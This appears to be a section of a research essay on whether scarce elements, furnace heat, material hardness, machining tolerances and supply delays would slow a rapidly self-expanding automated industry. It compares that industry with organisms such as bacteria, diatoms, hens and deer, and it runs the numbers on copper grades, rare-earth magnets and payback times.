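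### Copper from rock, carbon from air

The theoretical minimum energy needed to extract copper is below zero because its ore usually contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. In practice, producing a kilogram of copper still takes 37 megajoules. Typical ore is only 0.5% copper, so a mine has to dig up and grind about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

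A thinly spread element can still be easy to collect, though. Carbon is much more dilute in air than copper is in ore, with one tonne of carbon spread through roughly 5,600 tonnes of air. But air moves by itself, and carbon dioxide drifts into a leaf through its pores, dissolves, and meets an enzyme that captures one molecule at a time. Copper is fixed in rock, which somebody has to break into grains small enough to separate.

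A commenter on Forethought's research note concluded from this that extracting an element from solid rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting one from air or water. That is plausible for rare metals but wrong for iron. Iron ore is usually 30 to 65% iron, and making a kilogram of steel takes less energy than making a kilogram of sugar. This matters for copying speed because a fast-growing industry would use far more steel than any other metal.

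Miners also use the best ore first. In 1900, they worked copper ore with a grade of about 2%. They have since extracted some 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that the grade would then be 0.37%. It would fall to 0.25% if the economy grew to five times its present size, and to 0.15% at ten times. Halving the grade doubles the rock that must be mined for each tonne of copper, so a tonne would need twice as much mining equipment as today in an economy five times as large, and more than three times as much in one ten times as large.

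In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals instead of forming their own grains. The geologist Brian Skinner called this a mineralogical barrier in 1976. To extract the copper, miners would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Engineers can avoid most of the effects of a copper shortage by switching to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, although it is thicker. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. These penalties are modest, so copper shortages seem more likely to change equipment design than to stop industry from growing.

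Poorer ores hardly slow growth when the doubling time is about a year. Binder calculates that they lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year, which adds about eight days to each doubling. Binder attributes a larger slowdown to mining and energy together, and most of it comes from oil and gas.

### Organisms run short too

Living things have their own scarce elements. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the atoms come in tightly bound pairs that most organisms cannot split. Fertiliser factories and some bacteria can split them, but turning a kilogram of nitrogen into ammonia takes at least 24 megajoules. All other organisms depend on nitrogen that microbes, factories or lightning have already converted.

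Phosphorus is harder to replace, because every cell needs it for DNA and the air contains almost none. Lakes and soils get it mostly from rock that weathers slowly. When sewage or fertiliser adds more, algae can turn a clear lake green within weeks.

Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust but barely dissolves in seawater that contains oxygen. In roughly a third of the open ocean, algae have plenty of nitrogen but too little iron. When researchers added dissolved iron to such waters, the algae bloomed. Cells also need traces of zinc, manganese and cobalt, and the bacterial enzyme that splits nitrogen usually contains molybdenum.

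Organisms cope with these shortages by using very little of the scarce elements. Ocean algae, for example, typically contain more than 10,000 carbon atoms for each atom of iron. Organisms also use a supply that other organisms have collected and recycled. Laboratory media provide every necessary element in a form cells can absorb, which is one reason laboratory doubling times are so short.

A shortage can stop growth without slowing the earlier doublings. Bacteria in a flask can divide at nearly full speed until they have almost used up their scarcest nutrient, and then growth stops. Machines could also double quickly until they run out of an element, so the size of the world's reserves is weak evidence about how fast they could copy themselves. A scarce element slows copying from the start only if extracting it takes a large share of the replicator's energy, equipment or time.

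### What a large solar build-out would use up

Binder's two-week solar power system shows how soon shortages could arrive. The table compares the elements the system needs with known reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The calculation assumes that the system first replaces the world's present 18 terawatts of power and then doubles every 16 days.

| Element | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power system they could build (TW) | Time to run out |
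|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | At most 0.19 | 60 | 4 weeks |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Tin | 6.0 | 490 | 11 weeks |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 | 11 weeks |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 | 14 weeks |
| Lead | 95 | 1,600 | 15 weeks |
| Iron | 87,000 | 3,200 | 17 weeks |

The light-absorbing layer of the panels contains caesium and iodine. Binder thinks designers could leave out the caesium, and seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine, though extracting it would be more expensive. One region of the deep Pacific seabed holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. Geologists estimate that the world has five to six billion tonnes of copper, including undiscovered deposits. That would be enough to make panels covering most of the Earth's land.

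Reserves are a poor guide to the final limit because they grow when prices rise or mining improves, but they better indicate what a hurried industry could obtain. Finding a new source of iodine within five weeks would be very hard if nobody had prepared for it. Even after growth stopped, owners would have to recover the scarce elements from old film or keep mining them to replace worn-out panels.

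### Magnets in robot motors

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are probably the scarce elements people mention most often when discussing robots. A motor turns because one magnetic field pushes against another. Copper coils supply one field, and a permanent magnet can supply the other without current. The strongest permanent magnets, which contain neodymium, iron and boron, let a small, light motor produce enough turning force for a robot's knee or finger. Neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium make up more than a quarter of the magnet. A little dysprosium or terbium helps it stay magnetic when the motor gets hot.

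Alden, in *the robot boom has a magnet problem*, says a humanoid robot uses 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets. Magnets of that weight contain about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Nandi (2026), in *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, reports that Tesla's Optimus uses up to 3.5 kilograms of magnets.

Moderate numbers of robots would not strain the supply of rare earths much. Alden estimates that the electric cars sold in 2025 contained as much of the heat-resisting rare earths as 26 million humanoid robots would. Building ten million robots a year would take a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium that producers sold in 2024.

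But Elon Musk has forecast ten billion humanoids by 2040. The head of the research firm Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global (2026) that building them would take more than 100 times the world's current annual output of these magnets. If neodymium and praseodymium make up about a fifth of the rare earths in known reserves, the robots would also need more than half of the reserves of those two metals. The ground seems to contain enough, but mining would have to expand very quickly. Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to open. Exploration, permits and finance usually take up much of that time, and an automated economy might shorten them.

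The rare earths in each robot are cheap. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide cost about $120 a kilogram in February 2026, assuming that S&P Global's figure of $120,000 "per kg" should read "per tonne". At that price, an average robot contains about $130 worth, which is less than half a percent of the $30,000 that Binder expects a robot to cost. Obtaining rare earths is a small part of the work of copying a robot, though a sudden shortage could stop production altogether.

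A shortage of this kind began in April 2025, when China, which refines over 90% of the world's rare earths, started to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, according to Baystreet.ca's *Robot Wars*. China announced wider controls in October 2025 but soon suspended them after a summit with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. The April licensing rules still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

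Chip factories face the same difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has asked its suppliers for motors without these magnets. The controls are an obstacle to closure for any one country, since its robot industry cannot supply all its own materials. But the obstacle is political, and would not slow an industry with access to all the world's mines and refineries.

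### How much performance substitutes lose

The easiest substitute to obtain is ferrite, a magnetic material made mostly of iron oxide. According to Drives & Controls (2026), its magnetic force is at most a third of a rare-earth magnet's. The energy in a magnetic field rises with the square of its strength, so a ferrite magnet stores about a tenth as much energy.

Motors lose far less than that, because designers can make up for a weak magnet. The Japanese manufacturer Astemo has developed a 180-kilowatt ferrite motor for cars. EVMagz reports that the motor's working part is about 30% longer than a conventional motor's. Layers inside the rotor guide the magnetic field so that the steel produces some of the turning force. The coils also carry more current, and DirectIndustry (2026) reports that Astemo cools them with oil to stop them melting.

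Alden estimates that robot motors would be about 30% heavier for the same turning force. This should be acceptable in most joints but causes trouble in hands, where there is little room. Motors without magnets suit cars better than robots, because a robot holding a pose would need a constant current to maintain the field, which heats the joint and drains the battery. High gear ratios let a small motor move a heavy limb, so robots that use them need only about 2 kilograms of magnet.

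Iron nitride might eventually replace rare earths in strong magnets. It contains only iron and nitrogen, which are both abundant, and DirectIndustry gives its theoretical magnetic strength as 2.5 tesla, compared with 1.6 for the best neodymium magnets. But a permanent magnet must also resist being demagnetised by other fields, which *Unveiling potential candidates for rare-earth-free permanent magnet and magnetocaloric effect applications* (2025) lists as a basic requirement. Niron Magnetics (2026) plans to spend $1.8 billion on an iron nitride magnet plant in Alabama, so manufacturers may soon learn how well the material works at scale.

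Rare earths have little effect on doubling time, even if ferrite magnets are the only substitute. If motors make up a third of a robot's weight and ferrite makes them 30% heavier, the whole robot becomes 10% heavier. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so the extra material would come to roughly 0.14% of output. Substitutes can increase demand for other metals, though. Adamas Intelligence warns that some motors without rare earths would need more copper.

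### The human body as a robot

Forethought argues more generally that, in the long run, energy should limit the number of robots before raw materials do, because the human body is in effect a humanoid robot built from abundant materials.

Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen make up about 96% of the human body's weight, and calcium and phosphorus make up most of the rest. An adult contains roughly 4 grams of iron, 2 grams of zinc and a tenth of a gram of copper. Ten billion adults therefore contain about 1,000 tonnes of copper, which the world's mines produce in less than half an hour. Adamas Intelligence estimates that ten billion humanoid robots of the present kind could take four years of copper production. Muscles also move the body without any magnets, so the rare earths used in magnets cannot be essential to a strong and agile machine.

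This is good evidence about what is possible, but much weaker evidence about what engineers can build soon. Researchers have used living muscle to move small robots, but no factory makes working robot arms that way. The argument also covers only the robots. Forethought accepts that resources could still delay growth along the way but considers this unlikely, because substitution and better mining have always prevented shortages from capping economic growth. But the economy was then growing by a few percent a year, and people had decades to open mines and change designs. An industry that doubled every two weeks would have to do the same within months.

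The comparison with the body also weakens the sceptics' case about elements. Flies and people are made of nearly the same elements, yet flies can double their numbers in about a day, while people need about 18 years. Replicators made of common elements can differ thousands of times in copying speed, so much of that difference must come from how they grow and what they have to build.

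## Do heat, hardness and precision make machines slow to build?

Flies reproduce much faster than people, though both consist of nearly the same elements, so copying speed may depend less on ingredients than on how something is grown or manufactured. Industry smelts metal at temperatures that would destroy any cell, produces materials harder than most tissue, and cuts parts to within hundredths of a millimetre. Sceptics suspect that these processes make machines slower to copy than organisms.

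### Why metals need furnaces and enzymes don't

Molecules react only if they collide with enough energy to get over a barrier. The reaction rate therefore rises steeply with temperature:

reaction rate ∝ e^(−E / RT)

where E is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature above absolute zero and R is a constant. If the barrier is 100 kilojoules per mole, heating the ingredients from room temperature to 1,500 °C speeds up the reaction almost 400 trillion times. An enzyme lowers the barrier instead, by holding the molecules in a favourable position. Halving the same barrier at room temperature makes the reaction nearly 600 million times faster.

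Enzymes work on molecules that can drift into them, but nearly all the iron in a lump of ore sits inside solid crystals. A blast furnace extracts it with heat and gas. As Davis describes in *No magic wand* (2026), air at about 1,000 °C ignites coke (baked coal), which gives off carbon monoxide. The gas removes the oxygen from the ore, and liquid iron collects at the bottom with the molten waste floating on top. Melting separates the metal from the rock and lets workers pour it into a mould.

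Ceramics need heat for a different reason. A brickmaker starts with a shaped block of packed grains. In the kiln, atoms move across the points where the grains touch and join the grains into one solid. At room temperature, this would be too slow to be practical.

### Does heat cost time?

Binder estimated how long material would spend in each step of building the two-week solar power system if it never had to wait for transport or workers. The table lists some of those times alongside typical industrial temperatures.

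| Step | Typical temperature | Duration | What sets the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining copper or nickel in a water solution | 60 °C | 7 days | The electric current has to stay low |
| Making aluminium by electrolysis | 960 °C | 1 day | Passage through the molten bath |
| Firing porcelain | 1,300 °C | 1 day | Heating and cooling |
| Cooling cast steel | 1,500 °C at the start | 18 hours | Loss of heat to the air |
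| Breaking down hydrocarbons to make plastics | 850 °C | 12 hours | The reaction itself |

Copper refining is the slowest step and by far the coolest. Refiners use an electric current to move copper atoms through a solution from an impure plate to a pure one. At a typical 300 amperes per square metre, the pure plate thickens by about a millimetre a day. With a much stronger current, the copper would grow in branching spikes that trap impurities and can short-circuit the cell. A blast furnace doesn't have this problem, because its ore reacts throughout the furnace and not just on a flat surface.

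Doubling a slab's thickness roughly quadruples the time heat takes to escape from its middle, so a factory could cut the wait from hours to minutes by casting thin strip instead.

The main delay comes when a hot plant first starts up. Binder allows one to two weeks to bring a new furnace or kiln to its working temperature without cracking the lining. Everything that went into the furnace produces nothing during that time, although in a growing economy it could have been multiplying elsewhere. The cost of the wait is

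growth missed = 2^(waiting time / doubling time)

If the economy doubles once a year, waiting two weeks for the furnace to warm up multiplies its effective cost by 2^(14/365), an increase of about 3%. If the economy doubles every 16 days, the multiplier is 2^(14/16), an increase of 83%. Slow warming therefore hardly matters at the speed of Binder's automated economy but is a real burden at the speed of the solar design. Even there, processing materials and building and warming up the plants together lengthen the doubling time only from 13 days to 16, before any transport delays, so warming the furnaces adds at most three days.

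Withstanding heat doesn't take much extra equipment either. In Binder's design for an aluminium pot, the firebrick lining accounts for 74 of the 2,630 gigajoules needed to build it, or less than 3%. Carbon electrodes account for 60%, and a cold process would need electrodes too. Present-day steelworks are full of furnaces, yet their payback time in Binder's industry tables is only 18 days, so heat is evidently not the reason industry takes a year to double.

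### Making iron without a blast furnace

Several companies are trying to make iron at temperatures closer to those of a living cell, using electricity to remove the oxygen from the ore. *Electrifying ironmaking* (Basirat, 2026) gives the temperature range as 20 to 120 °C.

The steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the engineering company John Cockerill are developing one such process, called Volteron. Workers grind the ore, remove most of the waste rock and mix the powder into a strong solution of caustic soda at 110 °C. When they pass a current through the mixture, iron that is 99% pure builds up in plates a metre square. Binder's iron batteries use much the same chemistry when they charge. The American company Electra runs its process at 60 °C, on ore with as little as 30 to 35% iron.

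Neither company produces much iron yet. A pilot project that preceded Volteron made 4-kilogram samples. The first Volteron plant should make 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, but as of January 2026 its owners had not chosen a site, Davis reports. Electra planned to open a demonstration plant by mid-2026, according to Gallucci in *Electra announces deals with Meta, Nucor to scale its clean iron tech*. It would make 500 tonnes a year, while the world makes about 1.4 billion tonnes. In August 2026 Basirat put output from electrolytic ironmaking at "tonnes per day, at best". Widespread commercial use is unlikely before the early to mid-2030s, according to Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Molten Oxide Electrolysis and Electrowinning* (2026).

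High-temperature electrolysis is no further along. Boston Metal dissolves ore in a bath at about 1,600 °C and draws off liquid iron. In January 2026 the company had a serious technical setback at its plant in Brazil.

Both routes start with ore and use electricity, so they offer a rare direct comparison of hot and cold manufacturing. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission put the capital cost at $795 per tonne of steel for the hot route and $825 for the cold one. The hot route needs 4 megawatt-hours of energy per tonne and the cold one needs 4.2. An article from the steel industry association AIST (2024) says that low temperatures reduce the cost of Electra's plant, but the newer figures show no such saving. Both estimates extrapolate from pilot plants, so a difference of 4 or 5% means little, but if working cold greatly reduced the equipment needed, the capital costs should have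 shown it.

One reason it doesn't may be that plating needs so much surface. At 1,000 amperes per square metre, each square metre of plate gains about 17 kilograms of iron a day. A plant making a million tonnes a year would need about 16 hectares of plates, along with their wiring and tanks. The iron would still have to go through an electric furnace to become steel.

Plants that run at low temperatures are easier to stop and restart. Electra's chief executive, Sandeep Nijhawan, said in Fastmarkets' *Electrolysis could be key to net-zero steel future* that the company can run its ironmaking process whenever wind or solar power is available. An industry of such plants could do without most of its batteries. But in Binder's calculation, a solar power system whose electricity is used beside the panels would double in 10 days with batteries and 9.2 days without them, so low-temperature ironmaking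 might shorten each doubling by less than a day.

### Hard tissues can grow quickly

Organisms make both hard and soft materials, so we can use them to test whether hardness itself slows growth. A hen adds a shell about 0.3 millimetres thick to an egg in less than 20 hours, at under 40 °C (Gautron, Stapane and colleagues, *Avian eggshell biomineralization*, 2021). For about 12 of those hours, the shell gains a third of a gram an hour. Its crystals grow in a cell-free fluid with more dissolved calcium and carbonate than is stable, so the minerals readily come out of solution. The finished shell can bear more than 3 kilograms.

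The egg white takes only three and a half hours to form, although the hen makes much of its protein in advance. The yolk takes one to two weeks, according to the American Ceramic Society. It contains roughly nine grams of dry matter, so even though it is soft, it gains weight at less than a fifth of the shell's rate. The supply of calcium limits the hen more than the shell's hardness does. She needs two grams of calcium for every shell and takes about 40% of that from her bones, because she eats by day and makes most of the shell at night.

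Antlers are bone, but they grow much faster than the rest of the skeleton. They can lengthen by up to 2 centimetres a day, compared with at most 1 millimetre for human bone, according to *An ingenious design from nature*. Kierdorf and Kierdorf (2026), in *Views on Antlers Then and Now*, describe a well-fed red deer stag that produced a pair of antlers with a dry weight of 16.8 kilograms. Antlers take three and a half to five months to grow, so this stag must have added an average of more than 100 grams of dry bone a day.

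Antlers are strong despite growing so fast. They can withstand stresses of over 300 megapascals, according to *Calcium Orthophosphates in Nature, Biology and Medicine*, whereas ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250. Antler also takes more work to break than any other mammal bone, according to *Manganese Supplementation in Deer under Balanced Diet Increases Impact Energy*. But steel is more than ten times stiffer, so a crane made of antler would bend much further under the same load than a steel one of the same shape.

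Deer grow antlers quickly by building a rough version first. *Antiquity and fundamental processes of the antler cycle in Cervidae (Mammalia)* explains that a framework of mineralised cartilage lengthens ahead of the bone, which then forms around it. According to the Mississippi State University Deer Lab's *Antler Growth Cycle*, lengthening slows sharply in late summer while the antler finishes hardening. Some of the cartilage near the tips never turns into bone, which *Distribution, structure, and mineralization of calcified cartilage remnants in hard antlers* attributes to the antler's short life, since the deer sheds it within months. Binder's one-year solar panels similarly save effort by leaving out material that matters only for a longer life.

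Hardening can take much longer than growing. Bamboo shoots may lengthen by tens of centimetres a day, but the stems take a few years to reach full strength. Human tooth enamel, which is almost entirely mineral, thickens by only about four thousandths of a millimetre a day. Hard tissues therefore form at very different speeds, and hardness alone cannot explain why some form slowly. Mineral supply also matters. Growing antlers take up so much mineral that deer draw some of it from their own skeletons, as hens do, according to *Concentration of Macroelements and Trace Elements in Farmed Fallow Deer Antlers*.

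### Algae in glass cases

Diatoms provide the best test of whether a hard part must slow down a whole organism. These single-celled algae live inside cases of silica, the main ingredient of glass, and grow faster than other floating algae of the same size. *High Growth Rate of Diatoms Explained by Reduced Carbon Requirement* (Inomura, Pierella Karlusich and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer model to find out why. *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* also reports that diatoms have higher maximum growth rates for their size.

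A diatom uses 0.167 atoms of carbon to obtain the energy for depositing one atom of silicon. Adding one atom of carbon to the rest of the cell takes about 1.69, counting the atom itself. Even a diatom with a thick case has only 0.163 silicon atoms for each carbon atom, so the case's share of the total cost is

(0.163 × 0.167) / (1.691 + 0.163 × 0.167) = 1.6%

When the researchers assumed that silica takes as many resources to make as the rest of the cell, the model predicted much slower growth. They suggest that the silica case does structural work that other algae do with carbon, leaving more carbon for capturing light and making proteins. As this explanation predicts, the genes for the main proteins of the cell's internal skeleton were less active in diatoms in samples from around the world's oceans.

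The explanation is still a hypothesis. The low carbon content of diatoms is a measured input to the model, and the large fluid-filled spaces inside many diatoms could also explain it. But diatoms outgrow their softer rivals whether or not the model is right, which shows that a replicator can carry a hard, mineral structure without copying itself more slowly.

The cases are also very strong for their weight. Researchers who cut tiny beams from one measured a strength-to-weight ratio of 1,702 kilonewton-metres per kilogram, according to Scientific American's *Beams Built of Diatom Boast Record-Setting Strength*. Strong steel reaches about 250. Part of this advantage comes from the beams' small size, which leaves little room for the flaws where cracks begin. A bridge of diatom silica would therefore be much weaker for its weight.

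### What tissues cannot replace

Shell, bone and silica take organisms little energy to make, partly because their minerals are already bonded to oxygen. A diatom takes up dissolved silicon that is surrounded by oxygen and mainly has to concentrate it and join the pieces. Metalworkers have to break bonds of this kind. The speed at which organisms grow hard tissues is therefore good evidence about ceramics but weak evidence about metals.

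Some jobs require metals or other materials that no tissue provides. Nerves send signals over long distances by renewing a pulse along the way, but they cannot deliver power. Cable bacteria, which live in mud, pass current through protein fibres over several centimetres, but copper conducts thousands of times better. Heat is another limit. A diatom's silica would survive at 1,000 °C, but the living cell would burn, so no organism could grow or repair the lining of a working furnace.

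These limits don't apply to most covers, frames and supports, which could be made of ceramic, plastic or a wood-like material. But steelmaking has a short payback time, so replacing steel in these parts might not make machines much faster to build.

### Exact parts from chemistry

Cells need precise parts too. An enzyme works only if its folded shape holds the right molecules in the right place, often to within less than an atom's width. Chemistry provides this accuracy. All molecules of one kind have the same atoms joined in the same order, so a cell never has to measure its amino acids or trim them to size.

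A cell's ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid perhaps once in several thousand, so a protein of 300 amino acids has roughly a one in 20 chance of containing an error. But an amino acid can only be right or wrong, not slightly too long, so small errors don't build up from one part to the next. Many wrong amino acids have little effect, and cells destroy many of the proteins that fail to fold.

The finished molecules stick only to certain partners, so self-assembly can extend this accuracy to larger structures. Diatoms pattern their cases down to nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to *Understanding the Sub-Cellular Dynamics of Silicon Transportation and Synthesis in Diatoms*. *Visualization of the internal structure of Didymosphenia geminata frustules* explains that, within a species, the spacing of the lines on the case stays in the same range whether the cell is large or small.

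Large tissues are much less exact. Two leaves on one tree differ far more than two bolts from one box. Organisms can tolerate this variation because their parts grow together and adjust to one another. A thigh bone and its socket shape each other as a child grows, and nerves and muscles adapt to whatever length the leg reaches.

A machinist gets no such help, because metal doesn't come in convenient units of a fixed size. A cutting tool can leave a shaft 13 thousandths of a millimetre too thick as easily as 12. Tools wear, parts bend under the cutter, and a metre of steel lengthens by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre for each degree Celsius it warms. Designers therefore give each part a tolerance, the error they allow in its size or shape, and someone has to check that the part meets it.

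### How rough tools made accurate ones

The first accurate machines had to come from less accurate tools. In 1840, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described a way to gain accuracy, starting with three metal plates that are only roughly flat.

A worker coats the first plate with dye and rubs the second against it. The dye marks the high spots, and the worker scrapes them off. Repeating this makes the two plates fit, but they may not be flat, because a slight dome fits a slight hollow. The worker then fits the second plate to the third, and the third to the first, and repeats the cycle until every pair matches.

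Let a, b and c be the heights by which the middles of the three plates bulge, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when one bulges as much as the other is hollow, so the three fits require

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The first two equations make a equal to c, and the third then makes a, b and c all zero. So the plates can all fit each other only if they are flat. The worker also has to turn the plates during the work, because they could otherwise stay twisted.

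This method is slow, but it needs no tool more accurate than a scraper, because the accuracy comes from comparing the plates and correcting them. A good flat plate can serve as a reference for thousands of other surfaces, including the sliding guides in machine tools, so a self-expanding industry would need to repeat the process only occasionally.

### What tight tolerances cost

Precise parts need more machine time and heavier equipment, as well as skilled labour. A part may need a fast rough cut, then a slower fine one, then grinding and measurement. The machines must be heavy and stiff so that they don't bend, and the most precise work needs a room kept at a steady temperature. Robots could supply the skill cheaply, but they would still need the extra machine time and heavier equipment.

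Machine tools are a good test of the combined effect, since they are precise and are made by other machine tools. In Binder's tables, their payback time with 2017 methods is 29 days. If nothing else limited growth, they could double every 0.693 × 29 days, or about 20 days. That figure already includes the grinding and heavy frames that today's tolerances require. Precision in toolmaking would therefore hardly slow an economy that doubles once a year, but it would hold back one that could otherwise double every two weeks.

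This figure covers only the machine tools needed to make more machine tools, not the bearings, gauges and motors that come from other industries. But every industry in the same tables has a payback time of 41 days or less, so each could double within 28 days if nothing else held it back. So if precision slows the economy as a whole, it must do so mainly through the way industries depend on one another.

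### Making do with looser parts

Cheap sensing and labour could let designers relax many tolerances. Suppose a factory makes shafts and holes that can each be up to 10 thousandths of a millimetre too wide or too narrow. If it pairs them at random, the gap between shaft and hole can be off by up to 20 thousandths. If it measures every part, sorts the shafts and holes into five equal size ranges each and pairs the matching ranges, the gap will be off by at most four thousandths, even with the same cutting machines.

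Measurement can also be used to correct errors in a finished machine. Many machine tools move by turning a long screw, and the screw's thread is never perfectly even. Technicians can measure its errors once with a laser and store them in the controller, which then turns the screw slightly more or less to compensate. Similarly, a robot with a position sensor on its forearm can correct for worn or badly cut gears in its elbow.

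Some designs need little accuracy. If a light-absorbing layer in Binder's solar film were 20% too thin, it would still absorb about 97.5% of the light it can use, instead of 99%. Its maker can therefore accept a large error in thickness, as long as the layer has no holes.

The big disadvantage of individually fitted parts is that spares may not fit. This is partly why nineteenth-century gunmakers worked hard to make parts interchangeable. Ill-fitting spares would matter less in an industry that doubled every few weeks and scrapped its machines after a year, since only a tiny share of production would go to repairs.

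Some parts must be made precisely even if the machine has sensors to correct for errors. If one ball in a bearing is larger than the others, it carries too much of the load and wears out early, and no computer can redistribute the load while the bearing spins. A pump whose parts fit badly will leak, even if it has sensors.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much time looser designs could save overall. Machinery makes up 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so cutting the work of making it by a fifth would directly free about 3.4% of output. That gain would be useful, but far too small to shorten a year to weeks. Replacing accurate gears with sensors would also increase demand for computer chips, whose patterns are hundreds of times finer than the tolerances in a gearbox.

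## Do many separate parts and processes slow the copying?

Every industry in Binder's tables could double within 28 days if the others supplied whatever it needed, but together they take about seven months. Sceptics might say this is because industry divides its work among too many places. A bacterium makes all its proteins from about 20 amino acids with one kind of machine, the ribosome, inside one membrane, whereas the American economy has 398 sectors in the same tables, each with its own plants and suppliers.

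### How fast a ribosome can copy itself

Ribosomes make the protein for new ribosomes, so they have a payback time, just as solar panels do.

Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, work it out for *E. coli*. Each ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, and the fastest ribosomes link about 17 a second. Making the protein for one ribosome therefore takes

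7,500 / 17 = 441 seconds, or a little over 7 minutes

They treat this as the shortest possible doubling time for such a bacterium, however good its food. Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini (2024), in *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, give 6 minutes, mainly because they assume that a ribosome adds 21 amino acids a second. Ribosomes work faster in fast-growing cells. In *A stochastic model for simulating ribosome kinetics in vivo*, their speed rises from about 15 amino acids a second to about 21.

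Even in rich broth, *E. coli* takes 17 to 20 minutes to double, because its ribosomes also have to make the rest of the cell's protein. If all the ribosomes are working, then

growth rate per second = ribosomes' share of the cell's protein × 17 / 7,500

A cell that doubles every 20 minutes grows at a rate of 0.00058 per second, so ribosomes must make up about a quarter of its protein. A larger share would not necessarily make the cell grow faster. In the model that Belliveau and colleagues use, a cell with too many ribosomes runs short of amino acids, and each ribosome slows down.

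Protein is only about a third of a ribosome's weight. The rest is RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and a different machine makes it. Belliveau and colleagues estimate that each copy of the genes for this RNA can yield enough for about one ribosome per second, and the *E. coli* chromosome carries seven copies. Fast-growing cells start copying their DNA again before the previous round has finished, which gives them extra copies of these genes. Even so, the RNA supply is close to its maximum when the cells grow fastest.

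So a bacterium is more complex than the contrast with industry suggests. The same study covers about 4,000 kinds of *E. coli* protein, whose functions include taking in food, building the cell wall, generating energy and copying DNA. An economic sector can include many processes, so 4,000 proteins and 398 sectors are not strictly comparable. But thousands of different processes evidently don't prevent a cell from doubling in 20 minutes.

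### Why dividing the work need not slow growth

A cell makes up for a slow process by running many copies of it at once. One enzyme that helps make the fats in *E. coli*'s membrane handles only about one molecule a second. A cell that doubles in 5,000 seconds has to make 20 million of these fat molecules, so it needs about 4,000 copies of the enzyme. According to Belliveau and colleagues, ten times as many copies would add only about 1% to the cell's protein. Ribosomes are the exception, because they also have to make the protein for every extra ribosome.

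Dividing the work can even speed up copying. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, and each part takes one machine a day to make. If each machine makes a whole copy of itself, the population doubles every 100 days. Now suppose 100 machines each specialise in a different part. Together they complete a new machine every day, and it starts work at once. The population grows by 1% a day and doubles in 70 days.

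Ribosomes benefit in the same way. Their protein comes in many short pieces instead of one long chain, so several ribosomes can work on the same copy at once and finish it sooner. *Ribosomes are optimized for autocatalytic production* (Reuveni, Ehrenberg and Paulsson, 2017) proves mathematically that having 55 to 80 small pieces of similar length speeds up the copying. A ribosome with one long chain would double in 7.4 minutes at best, by the same arithmetic as for the 100-part machine, and one with 55 equal pieces would double in a little over 5 minutes. The 7-minute limit is therefore a payback time, and the shortest doubling time is about 0.7 times as long.

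A simplified economy also shows why Binder's industries seem to double so much faster separately than together. Suppose there are ten industries, and each makes one unit of its product a day. Building enough plant for any one industry to make one more unit a day takes 30 units from each of the ten. An industry's payback time, measured in its own product, is therefore 30 days, so it could double in about 21 days if the other nine supplied everything else it needed. But adding one unit a day to all ten takes 300 units from each industry, which is 300 days' output. The ten together therefore double every 0.693 × 300 days, or about seven months.

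Merging the ten industries into one company would not help, because the company would need just as much equipment. This economy is slowed by the amount of equipment it needs for each unit of output. The number of industries only determines how small a share of that equipment each one has.

One industry can still hold back the rest if it needs a lot of its own product to expand, as the electricity industry does when it relies on today's solar farms. Separate plants can also slow growth when goods have to wait between them.

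### What waiting costs

The effect of a supply delay on growth follows from a short calculation. Take a solar power system with payback time T that puts all its output into building more of itself. Without delays, it grows by 1/T of its size each day. With a delay of D days, the equipment that starts work today came from the output of D days ago, when the system was smaller by a factor of exp(λD). So

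λ = exp(−λD) / T, or λT × exp(λD) = 1

Binder's design with batteries and a 1,000 km power line has a payback time of 10.4 days, not counting the energy used to build factories. The equation has no simple solution for λ, but trying different values gives these results:

| Delay | Growth rate λ (per day) | Doubling time | Share of committed energy still tied up in unfinished equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
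| None | 0.096 | 7.2 days | 0% |
| 3 days | 0.076 | 9.1 days | 20% |
| 10 days | 0.055 | 12.5 days | 42% |
| 30 days | 0.034 | 20 days | 64% |
| 90 days | 0.018 | 38 days | 81% |

The doubling time can be shorter than the delay. With a 30-day delay, the system doubles every 20 days, because the output of the panels already working keeps going toward new ones while earlier orders are on their way. A delay adds at most 0.693 times its own length to the doubling time, and a long delay adds a smaller fraction of its length.

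Delays of weeks therefore cannot explain why automated industry would take a year to double. To lengthen this system's doubling time from a week to a year, the delay would have to exceed five and a half years. In an economy that would otherwise double in a year, a 30-day delay adds only about 20 days to the doubling time.

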